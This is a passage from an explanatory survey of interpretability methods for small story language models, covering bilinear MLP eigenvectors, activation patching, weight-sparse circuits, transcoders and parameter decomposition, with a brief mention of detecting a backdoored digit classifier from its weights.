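*Weight-based Decomposition* did this for one-layer models trained on a cleaned copy of TinyStories. The formula is exact for these models because they have no layer normalization, and leaving out the normalization did not affect their validation loss. The strongest words before "girl" include "little" and "young", and the strongest after it include "named" and "who". The direct path generally handles the clearest pairs, such as "each other" and "thank you". The MLP has more influence on pieces of words with several possible endings, such as "pre", which could become "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer".

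The same method can include an attention head by pairing the current token with an earlier one that the head attends to. For one head, 99 of the 100 strongest weights for predicting a quotation mark combine a verb such as "said" or "shouted" with a comma or colon. This pattern clearly shows how the model opens a line of dialogue, and it was found without using any stories.

Finke and colleagues used word-pair tables to compare the effects of two corpora, TinyStories and SimpleStories. They trained one bilinear model on each. Both models have one layer, a width of 512 and 8 million parameters, more than half of them in the embeddings. They report about 10 million entries per table, although a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens would give nearly 17 million. Most entries look like random noise around zero, so the researchers grouped the 10,000 largest by type.

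| | TinyStories model | SimpleStories model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest pair | Start of story, "once" | "anx", "iety" |
| Pairs of pieces from one word | About 80% of the top 100 | Nine of the ten examples shown from the top 100 |
| Pairs of whole words | More common; "once upon" ranks 70th | Spread more evenly through the 10,000 |
| Stray characters | 6–10% of the largest entries | None among the examples shown |

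Most pairs in both tables are pieces of the same word, as expected, since "iety" almost always follows "anx". The whole-word pairs differ, probably because TinyStories repeats stock phrases so often. Someone with only the weights could tell how the stories usually begin and that the text had an encoding error.

The tables give little support to Finke and colleagues' claim that SimpleStories improves interpretability. "Once upon" is one of the easiest entries to explain, so having fewer entries like it doesn't make a model easier to understand. The tables do show that someone studying a SimpleStories model will spend less time on stock phrases and encoding errors.

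The comparison also involves only one model per corpus and leaves out attention. It doesn't show how much of each model's behavior the 10,000 entries explain, which one could test by setting all the other entries to zero and measuring the loss. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no good substitute for researchers' own judgment of how easy a model is to work with. A more direct test would be to ask several researchers to explain the same behavior in both models, without telling them which corpus each was trained on.

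### The circuit that reverses sentiment after "not"

In a deeper model, the unembedding vectors are less useful as output directions for the middle layers, because later layers process the middle layers' outputs. Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. They used a six-layer bilinear model with a width of 512 and about 33 million parameters, trained on cleaned TinyStories. At each layer, one SAE reconstructs the MLP's input and another reconstructs its output. Each SAE has 2,048 latents, of which 30 are active per token.

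For an output latent, they used its encoder direction as $u$ and calculated $Q$. The interaction between two input latents with directions $d_b$ and $d_c$ is $d_b^\top Q\, d_c$. There are about two million such pairs for each output latent, but 30 input latents are active at each token, so at most 465 pairs matter there.

Two output latents in layer 4 are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises the probability of "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues call them not-good and not-bad, after the phrases they help complete. Their decoder directions are almost exact opposites (cosine similarity −0.975), so the model probably represents both on a single scale.

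The strongest interactions for the not-good latent are between input latents that respond to negation and input latents that raise the probability of negative words. A latent from one group interacts strongly and positively with a latent from the other, but hardly at all with itself. The output latent therefore requires both kinds to be active, as in the AND gate. If the current word is "not" and the story suggests a next word like "bad", the MLP pushes the prediction toward "good". An input latent for positive words has the opposite effect.

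The eigenvalues fit this description. The not-good latent has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Suppose the "not" and "bad" inputs have length one and lie halfway between the two eigenvectors, as in the two-dimensional example. Either input alone gives $0.5 \times 0.62 - 0.5 \times 0.66 = -0.02$, which is close to zero. Both together give $2 \times 0.62 = 1.24$. Replacing "bad" with its opposite gives $2 \times (-0.66) = -1.32$, which keeps the not-good latent inactive.

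The real latents don't lie exactly halfway, and the other eigenvectors contribute too. Across the text that Pearce and colleagues tested, the output of the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation. At tokens where the latent was active, the correlation was 0.76, so the two eigenvectors account for about 58% of the variation in its strength there.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. It shows that the method can find a rule in a story model's weights that makes sense to a reader, but not how many of the layer's other output latents can be explained as clearly. To check whether the model relies on the circuit, one could remove the two eigenvectors' contribution and see whether the model still tends to predict "good" after "not" in sad stories.

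### How many eigenvectors a latent needs

In a broader test, Pearce and colleagues approximated the activations of many output latents, using each latent's largest eigenvectors, and compared the results with the real activations. They ran the test about two-thirds of the way through each of three bilinear models. One was the six-layer TinyStories model. The other two were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and have 12 layers with 162 million parameters and 16 layers with 335 million parameters.

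A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and adding more steadily improved it. With two, most latents had a correlation above 0.75. The low correlations were mostly for latents with weak activations. These results are better evidence than the "not" circuit, because nobody picked the latents for being easy to explain. They also suggest that low-rank structure isn't limited to models trained on simple stories.

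However, these correlations cover only the tokens where the latent was active. Pearce and colleagues excluded the other tokens because noise dominates there and the correlations are generally lower. An explanation should also predict when a latent is inactive, and two eigenvectors could be accurate on the active tokens while wrongly predicting activity on others. Counting these false positives would be a simple addition.

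The result also depends heavily on how long the SAE was trained. For the larger FineWeb model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs with larger dictionaries, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their latents with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | Average correlation | Loss recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
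| 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The correlation more than tripled while the usual quality measures barely changed. Someone who stopped early because the reconstruction had leveled off would wrongly conclude that the MLP's computations need many eigenvectors. The correlation was still rising at the end of the longest run, so even that run may have been too short.

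The table also shows how much this weight-based method depends on data in a deep model. The matrix $Q$ is exact for any direction $u$, but $u$ comes from an SAE trained on text. If the SAE has absorbed a general concept into narrower latents, the analysis will explain the narrower latents accurately but miss the general one.

### When an eigenvector mixes several things

The method can recover a network's whole computation when that computation is simple. Pearce and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which a network labels images of handwritten digits according to a hidden rule. The rule labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on the task, and its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture. Because the network squares the image's projection onto the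 eigenvector, it responds equally to the picture and its negative, as the rule requires.

In language models, the same property can combine unrelated contexts in one eigenvector. *Weight-based Decomposition* looked for what makes a one-layer TinyStories model predict "swim". It used the unembedding vector for "swim" minus the average for nine other verbs as the output direction, because "swim" alone mostly produced patterns that fit any verb. One positive eigenvector responds to sea animals as the subject, and a negative one responds to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the largest positive eigenvector responds both to "love to", which could come before any verb, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

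These descriptions come from the text that most activated each eigenvector. The eigenvectors come only from the weights, but naming them can still mislead, as naming neurons can.

Eigenvectors also have to be at right angles, while concepts often overlap. Suppose a model predicts "swim" for two reasons, a fish in the story (direction $a$) and a pool nearby (direction $b$). Both directions have length one, their dot product is 0.6, and the output is $(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$. The eigenvectors point along $a + b$ and $a - b$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. One responds to fish and pools together and the other to the difference between them, so neither represents just a fish or just a pool. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest using sparse dictionary methods on the weights, which allow overlapping directions.

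### Applying this to models that aren't bilinear

Deployed language models generally don't have bilinear MLPs, but researchers can convert a gated model into a bilinear one by gradually removing its smooth function while continuing to train it. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using 400 million tokens on a single graphics card. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.

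The conversion takes little compute, but *Weight-based Decomposition* warns that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways. Findings about the converted model may therefore not hold for the original, so the paper recommends using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, approximated an unmodified network with a quadratic formula of the same form as a bilinear MLP. On handwritten digits, the approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a network with one hidden layer. Their derivation assumes the inputs follow a bell curve or a mixture of several. This assumption fits the digit images unusually well, but it probably fits the inputs to a story model's MLP less well, because most concepts are absent from most tokens. TinyModel would be a good test, since it has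 ReLU MLPs and no layer normalization.

It may also be possible to build larger models this way from the start. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb. Using bilinear MLPs instead of SwiGLU made almost no difference. Also replacing the attention softmax with a product required about 4% more data to reach the same loss. But in smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the versions built from products did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size.

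### Analyzing several layers together

The analysis so far explains one MLP at a time. A simple way to extend it to several layers is to use each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer before it. But in a model of width 512, this gives up to 262,144 eigenvectors for a single output token after two layers and 134 million after three, even without attention.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, instead decomposed a stack of bilinear layers as a whole. They trained a three-layer network to read digits in photographs of house numbers. It was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network, and they could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. Each part of the network seemed to use 83 to 229 dimensions when analyzed separately, but only 2 to 13 when the network was analyzed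 as a whole, because a layer's weights also cover inputs and outputs that the rest of the network doesn't use. The "not" circuit comes from one layer's weights, so it could also look simpler if the analysis included the layers around it.

Comparing two networks has also become easier. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate a similarity score for two bilinear networks from their weights alone. The score measures how closely the networks' outputs would agree, on average, over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. It is exactly 1 only if the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. The two versions of the AND gate would score 1, although their neurons look completely different.

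Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on a digit classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it classify any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not reveal the change, because none of them contained the diamond. The weight-based score did reveal it and linked it to the digit 9. The researchers also applied the score to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. The score could be used to check whether a simplified version of a story model still computes the same thing as the original, although a score based on random inputs may count differences that never matter in stories.

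The field is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, counts only three substantive works that apply tensor methods to interpretability, including the one on bilinear MLPs. Every paper described here that analyzes a network this way has Thomas Dooms or Alice Rigg as an author. The six-layer story model would be a good subject for an independent test. Another group could draw a hundred output latents at random, describe each from its largest eigenvectors, and count how many descriptions predict the latent's activity on new stories.

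## Tracing a computation across layers and splitting the weights into parts

The circuit that predicts "good" after "not" in a sad story sits in a single layer, but most behavior takes several steps. To write "she" after "When Mia ran to the beach," a story model has to identify Mia as a female name, carry that information to the comma and use it there to choose a pronoun. Researchers usually find the responsible circuit by running the model on two nearly identical prompts and swapping activations between the runs.

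### Swapping activations between two prompts

For the pronoun example, the procedure is:

1. Fix a behavior and measure it with one number. Here it could be $D$, the logit for "she" minus the logit for "he".
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "When Mia ran to the beach," and "When Leo ran to the beach,". The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that all later tokens line up.
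3. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Then run the Leo prompt again, but replace the output of one part, such as an attention head at the comma, with its output from the Mia prompt. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Repeat this for every part, over many pairs, and keep the parts whose swap changes $D$ the most.
5. Test whether these parts are sufficient. Let them process the Mia prompt while holding every other part at its output from the Leo prompt, and see whether the model still predicts "she".

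Suppose $D$ is 3 on the Mia prompt, −3 on the Leo prompt and 1.5 after swapping one head. The share of the difference that this head accounts for is

$$\frac{D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{Leo}}}{D_{\text{Mia}} - D_{\text{Leo}}} = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.75$$

Swapping is more specific than setting a part to zero. Both prompts call for a pronoun, so a head that only signals "a pronoun comes next" has nearly the same output in both, and swapping it changes little. Setting it to zero would make "she" less likely, so the head would wrongly look like part of the gender circuit.

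Swapping activations in both directions is useful because one direction can miss redundant heads. If two heads both carry Mia's gender and either one is enough, putting Leo's activation into one of them on the Mia prompt changes little, so both heads look unimportant. Putting Mia's activation into either head on the Leo prompt reveals that head's effect.

### Three circuits in sparse story models

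Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for circuits in weight-sparse transformers trained on SimpleStories. In an ordinary MLP, every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, so even a circuit with few neurons has thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections.

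Drori copied their method almost exactly. The sparse models have two layers and widths of 1,024 to 4,096, and only one weight in 64 to one in 500 is nonzero. Drori compared them with an ordinary model of width 128 and trained each model on 2 billion tokens.

Drori found the circuits by pruning instead of swapping. A node here is a single number inside the model, such as one neuron's activation or one entry of a head's value vector. Pruning learns which nodes it can set to zero while the model still does well on a narrow task. There were three tasks:

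| Task | Example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | when leo ran to the beach, he | "he" or "she", to match the name |
| Name recall | when rita was at the house, alex hugged her | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
| Question marks | why do you want that key? | a question mark or a period |

The name-recall circuit has to ignore the second name, and it uses position to do so. In the second layer, one value node responds to male names and another to female names. The attention head's queries and keys make it attend most strongly to the start of the prompt, so the information it carries forward comes mostly from the first name. If that name is female, a node in the head's output is positive and lowers the logit for "him".

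The question-mark circuit detects word order in the same way. A value node is positive on words such as "why", "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns, and the head again attends more to earlier tokens, so the total is positive for "do you" and negative for "you do". These explanations involve only a handful of nodes. For the pronoun task, about ten nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05, meaning the pruned model gave the right pronoun a typical probability of over 95%.

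All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model on the pronoun and name-recall tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse, although larger models improve the trade-off. Gao and colleagues call sparse models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and doubt that anyone will use the method to train the most capable models directly. The expense is much less of an obstacle for story models.

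### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori then found that the pruned circuits often didn't match what the full models did. One test used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Training on stories would not teach a model to do this, yet pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit needed three times as many nodes as the real one, but 30 is still very few.

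In a comment on the post, someone who works on parameter decomposition suggested how this can happen. If two neurons add 5 and −5 to the logit for "when", they cancel out, but deleting the second makes the model predict "when". A large network has so many opposing contributions that a search over which nodes to delete can produce almost any output.

In another test, Drori compared the same nodes before and after pruning. The head in the pronoun circuit attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned one, because pruning removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond only to names. In the name-recall task, one node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. A node that separated questions from statements in the pruned model did not do so in the full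 one.

The pruned circuits could also behave differently from the full model on new prompts. In every prompt used for pruning on the name-recall task, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by reading the second name and choosing the other gender. These methods give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model of width 3,072 was right on 81% of such prompts, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of those runs left only the circuit that reads the second name, which gets same-gender prompts wrong.

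Pairs of prompts that change the first name and keep the second would prevent this mistake, because a circuit that uses only the second name would give the same output for both prompts. Drori did not swap activations between such pairs, so it is unclear whether swapping would recover more faithful circuits in these models.

Layer normalization contributes to the problem. A pruned model has fewer parts writing to its residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and magnifies what remains. A few nodes can then have an effect that originally took many. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from the model of width 3,072 then did better on same-gender prompts, but those from the model of width 1,024 did worse. TinyModel has no normalization, so pruning it would show how much of the problem remains without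 it.

Setting removed nodes to zero may also have made Drori's circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues instead set them to their average activation. With averages, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes instead of ten, and Drori thinks in hindsight that these larger circuits may have been more faithful.

### Transcoders

Computation is hard to trace through an ordinary model's MLP because the neurons are polysemantic and many are active at once. Even with a sparse autoencoder on the MLP's output, the analyst has to go through thousands of neurons to connect a latent to anything in the MLP's input.

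A transcoder replaces the MLP instead. It has an encoder and a decoder, like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to return the MLP's output. Each latent $i$ reads from the residual stream along its encoder weights $e_i$ and writes to it along its decoder direction $d_i$. A latent $j$ with activation $f_j$ therefore directly adds $f_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$ to the input of latent $i$ in a later layer at the same token. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only $f_j$ varies between stories.

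If an attention head carries the information to a later token, the contribution is

$$A\, f_j\, (e_i \cdot W_O W_V d_j)$$

where $A$ is the attention weight between the two tokens. Suppose a latent for female names has an activation of 2 on "Mia", a head at the comma gives "Mia" an attention weight of 0.5, and the product in parentheses is 0.8. The head then adds 0.8 to the input of a later latent that raises the logit for "she". The formula treats $A$ as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to "Mia".

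Nabeshima's ready-made transcoders cover all four of TinyModel's MLPs. The command `lm['M2N100'](tok_ids)` returns the activation of latent 100 in the layer 2 transcoder on a given text. A user can start from a latent that matters for a prediction, calculate what contributes to its input, and trace the largest contributions back to the words of the story. Because TinyModel has no layer normalization, the contributions add up exactly to the latent's input when an error term for each transcoder is included.

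That error term can hide part of the circuit. Nabeshima's documentation gives neither the transcoders' L0 nor the loss with them inserted, so it makes sense to measure both before tracing. Feature absorption can also interfere, because a path from "female name" to "she" may be missing when the name is Lily.

A transcoder can also return the right output while computing it differently from the MLP. TinyModel's MLPs use ReLU, as transcoders do, so the two have the same form, but their weights are different. A transcoder is trained on activations from stories and may not match the MLP on other text. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid these problems by splitting up the model's own weights.

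### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part is a rank-one matrix that measures how far its input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. If the input is at right angles to $v_c$, the part outputs zero. There can be more parts than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts that the model stores in superposition.

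A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, and most are useless. The method searches for one in which the parts sum to the original weights, only a few are needed on any one input, and each does as little as possible. The parts an input doesn't need must also be removable in any combination without changing the model's output on that input.

A matrix with a single entry of 1 shows why the last condition matters. Suppose it passes on "female" for both "princess" and "queen". A bad decomposition could split it into three parts, $1 = 1 + 1 - 1$, with the first assigned to "princess", the second to "queen" and the third to neither. The parts add up to the original weight, and the first alone gives the right output of 1 on "princess", as the second does on "queen". But "princess" supposedly doesn't need the second or third part, and removing only the third gives an output of 2.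 The claim that the two words have separate mechanisms therefore fails.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a 2025 method, checks such combinations at random. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe how it works. A small network estimates the importance $g_c(x)$ of each part on input $x$, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

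$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top$$

A part with importance 1 always stays, and a part with importance 0 can have any strength. The loss penalizes the gap between the sum of the parts and the real weights, the change in the model's output when $W'(x)$ replaces $W$, and the total importance. The output term pushes importances up where a part matters, and the importance term pushes the rest toward zero.

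Parameter decomposition was first applied to toy networks with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method can recover such mechanisms even when they are in superposition or span several neurons.

### From toy networks to small transformers

Christensen and Smith extended the method to transformers. They let the network that estimates importance use the other tokens too, because the same word can matter in one place and not in another, as "bank" does in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager".

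The test model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contained random tokens and a special marker that appeared twice, the second time at the end. The model had to output the token that followed the first marker, which it can do only in two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker, which adds the information that a marker came before it. In the second layer, the final marker uses this information to attend to the token and copy it.

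The decomposition found this circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed one part each, active almost only at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix used 11 parts, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, which a single direction can't do. This is good evidence that the method works when the circuit is already known.

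They also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Together, the sentences used 96 parts. Removing the direction of one part that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely without affecting the basketball sentence. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked about golf's most famous athlete, so the part seems to make the connection only from athlete to sport. Two sentences use only a tiny share of GPT-2's weights, and training can write new computations into parts that those sentences leave unused. Christensen and Smith added a loss to discourage this.

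### Testing the worst combination

Random tests can miss a bad decomposition because the effects of its spare parts can cancel out. Suppose 50 spare parts each add 1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 1. Setting their strengths at random typically changes the output by only about 3, since the effects mostly cancel. Keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones changes it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search for bad combinations. At each training step, the search adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unneeded parts to do as much damage as possible, and the decomposition is trained to withstand this.

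Bushnaq and colleagues used the method on a language model with four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters. Its layers hold about 28 million of these, the same as in TinyStories-33M, but it was trained on The Pile, a broad public collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. They split the 24 matrices in its layers into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 of these parts ended up in use, fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, and a typical token needed 205, an average of eight or nine per matrix.

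They give no reason for choosing The Pile when they describe the model. Two of their case studies, on closing angle brackets and completing emoticons, would not have been possible with a model trained on TinyStories. They also used a smaller model trained on SimpleStories, but they mention it in only one sentence, as one of several models in which giving the method more parts did not increase the number it used. In the main experiment, that number stayed about the same when the method was given anywhere from half to four times the standard number of parts, while larger transcoders kept splitting latents into narrower ones, so the method has an advantage over sparse dictionaries in this respect.

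The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the parts with some importance on each token raised it to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails if the search for bad combinations runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search, because a long one can exploit random interference between parts that is unrelated to the mechanism. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

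When each method was trained in its usual way, the parts preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. This lead disappeared when the methods had the same training objectives, though the transcoders did worse when tested under conditions that differed from their training. The parts were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

Parameter decomposition also applies directly to attention, which transcoders do not cover. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention, while removing other query parts changed it very little. One behavior can therefore be spread over several heads, and someone who examines heads one at a time, as Eldan and Li did, could miss that.

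### How the model predicts "her" for the princess

One of the circuits would suit a story model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues first pruned the parts it doesn't need. They then estimated the direct effect of each remaining part on each later one by multiplying the earlier part's activation and importance by how strongly the later part responds to a small change in the earlier one.

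The two strongest paths make sense. One starts at "princess", passes through the first layer's MLP and reaches "lost" through attention in the last layer. It carries the information that the character is female, and removing its last part from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other starts at "lost" and makes words like "her" more likely in general, since the sentence needs an object.

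The number of parts in the circuit depends on the test. Pruning without the search for bad combinations left six parts, which form these two paths. With only those parts active, the model assigned "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. That is a reason for caution, because an explanation shouldn't assign a higher probability than the model it explains. When the search chose which of the other parts to keep alongside the six, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce "her" on their own, but in the full model other parts must be suppressing computations that favor different words.

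Pruning with the search left 150 parts. In the worst case the search then found, the probability of "her" fell only to 0.443, but that drop shows that even this circuit is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150 parts, so researchers now have to choose between a short explanation that leaves out much of the computation and a longer one that nobody has fully interpreted.

For "The prince lost", pruning kept 160 parts, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit at the same positions. The prince circuit lacks the path that carries the gender of "princess". Its six-part version contains parts that are active for both genders, and it predicts "his" even when the prompt is about a princess. The model may treat "his" as the default and switch to "her" only when something marks the character as female. Swapping activations between the two prompts could test this.

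Knowing what a part does can also let researchers edit the model. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one emoticon part writes, so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. They had also picked this case because its parts were unusually clean.

### Reading one weight at a time

In a weight-sparse model, individual weights might be simple enough to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this on MLP weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then described the affected tokens with short Python functions. To check a description, they restored the weight only where the function applied. A good description had to recover at least 75% of the lost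 performance there and at most 25% everywhere else, and it could cover no more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Training text | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | SimpleStories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | SimpleStories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
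| Pythia-70M, ordinary | The Pile | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for weights with a single short description, which doesn't match these results. For the sparse story model, the strictest figure is about one weight in ten, over six times the rate in the ordinary story model. Both models trained on the same corpus, so the simplicity of the text can't explain the difference. The study also examines a circuit for closing quotation marks, but it comes from the Python model and closes strings in code rather than dialogue.

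In the sparse story model, the individual weights of one neuron reveal more about it than its top examples do. The neuron is active on "whispered", "announced" and "said", so anyone reading only those examples would call it a speech-verb neuron. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 of its 86 nonzero input weights with the strongest effects. Six raise its activation on speech verbs, and three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", which appear in similar places in a story. Seven respond to commas and periods, and the rest to narrower patterns. Some of these weights don't meet the 75% threshold, including one that seems to respond to "would" and "could".

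These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most of them depend only on whether the current token is on a short list. A weight that matters only when the character speaking is a woman would probably count as unexplained, even if its role were clear.
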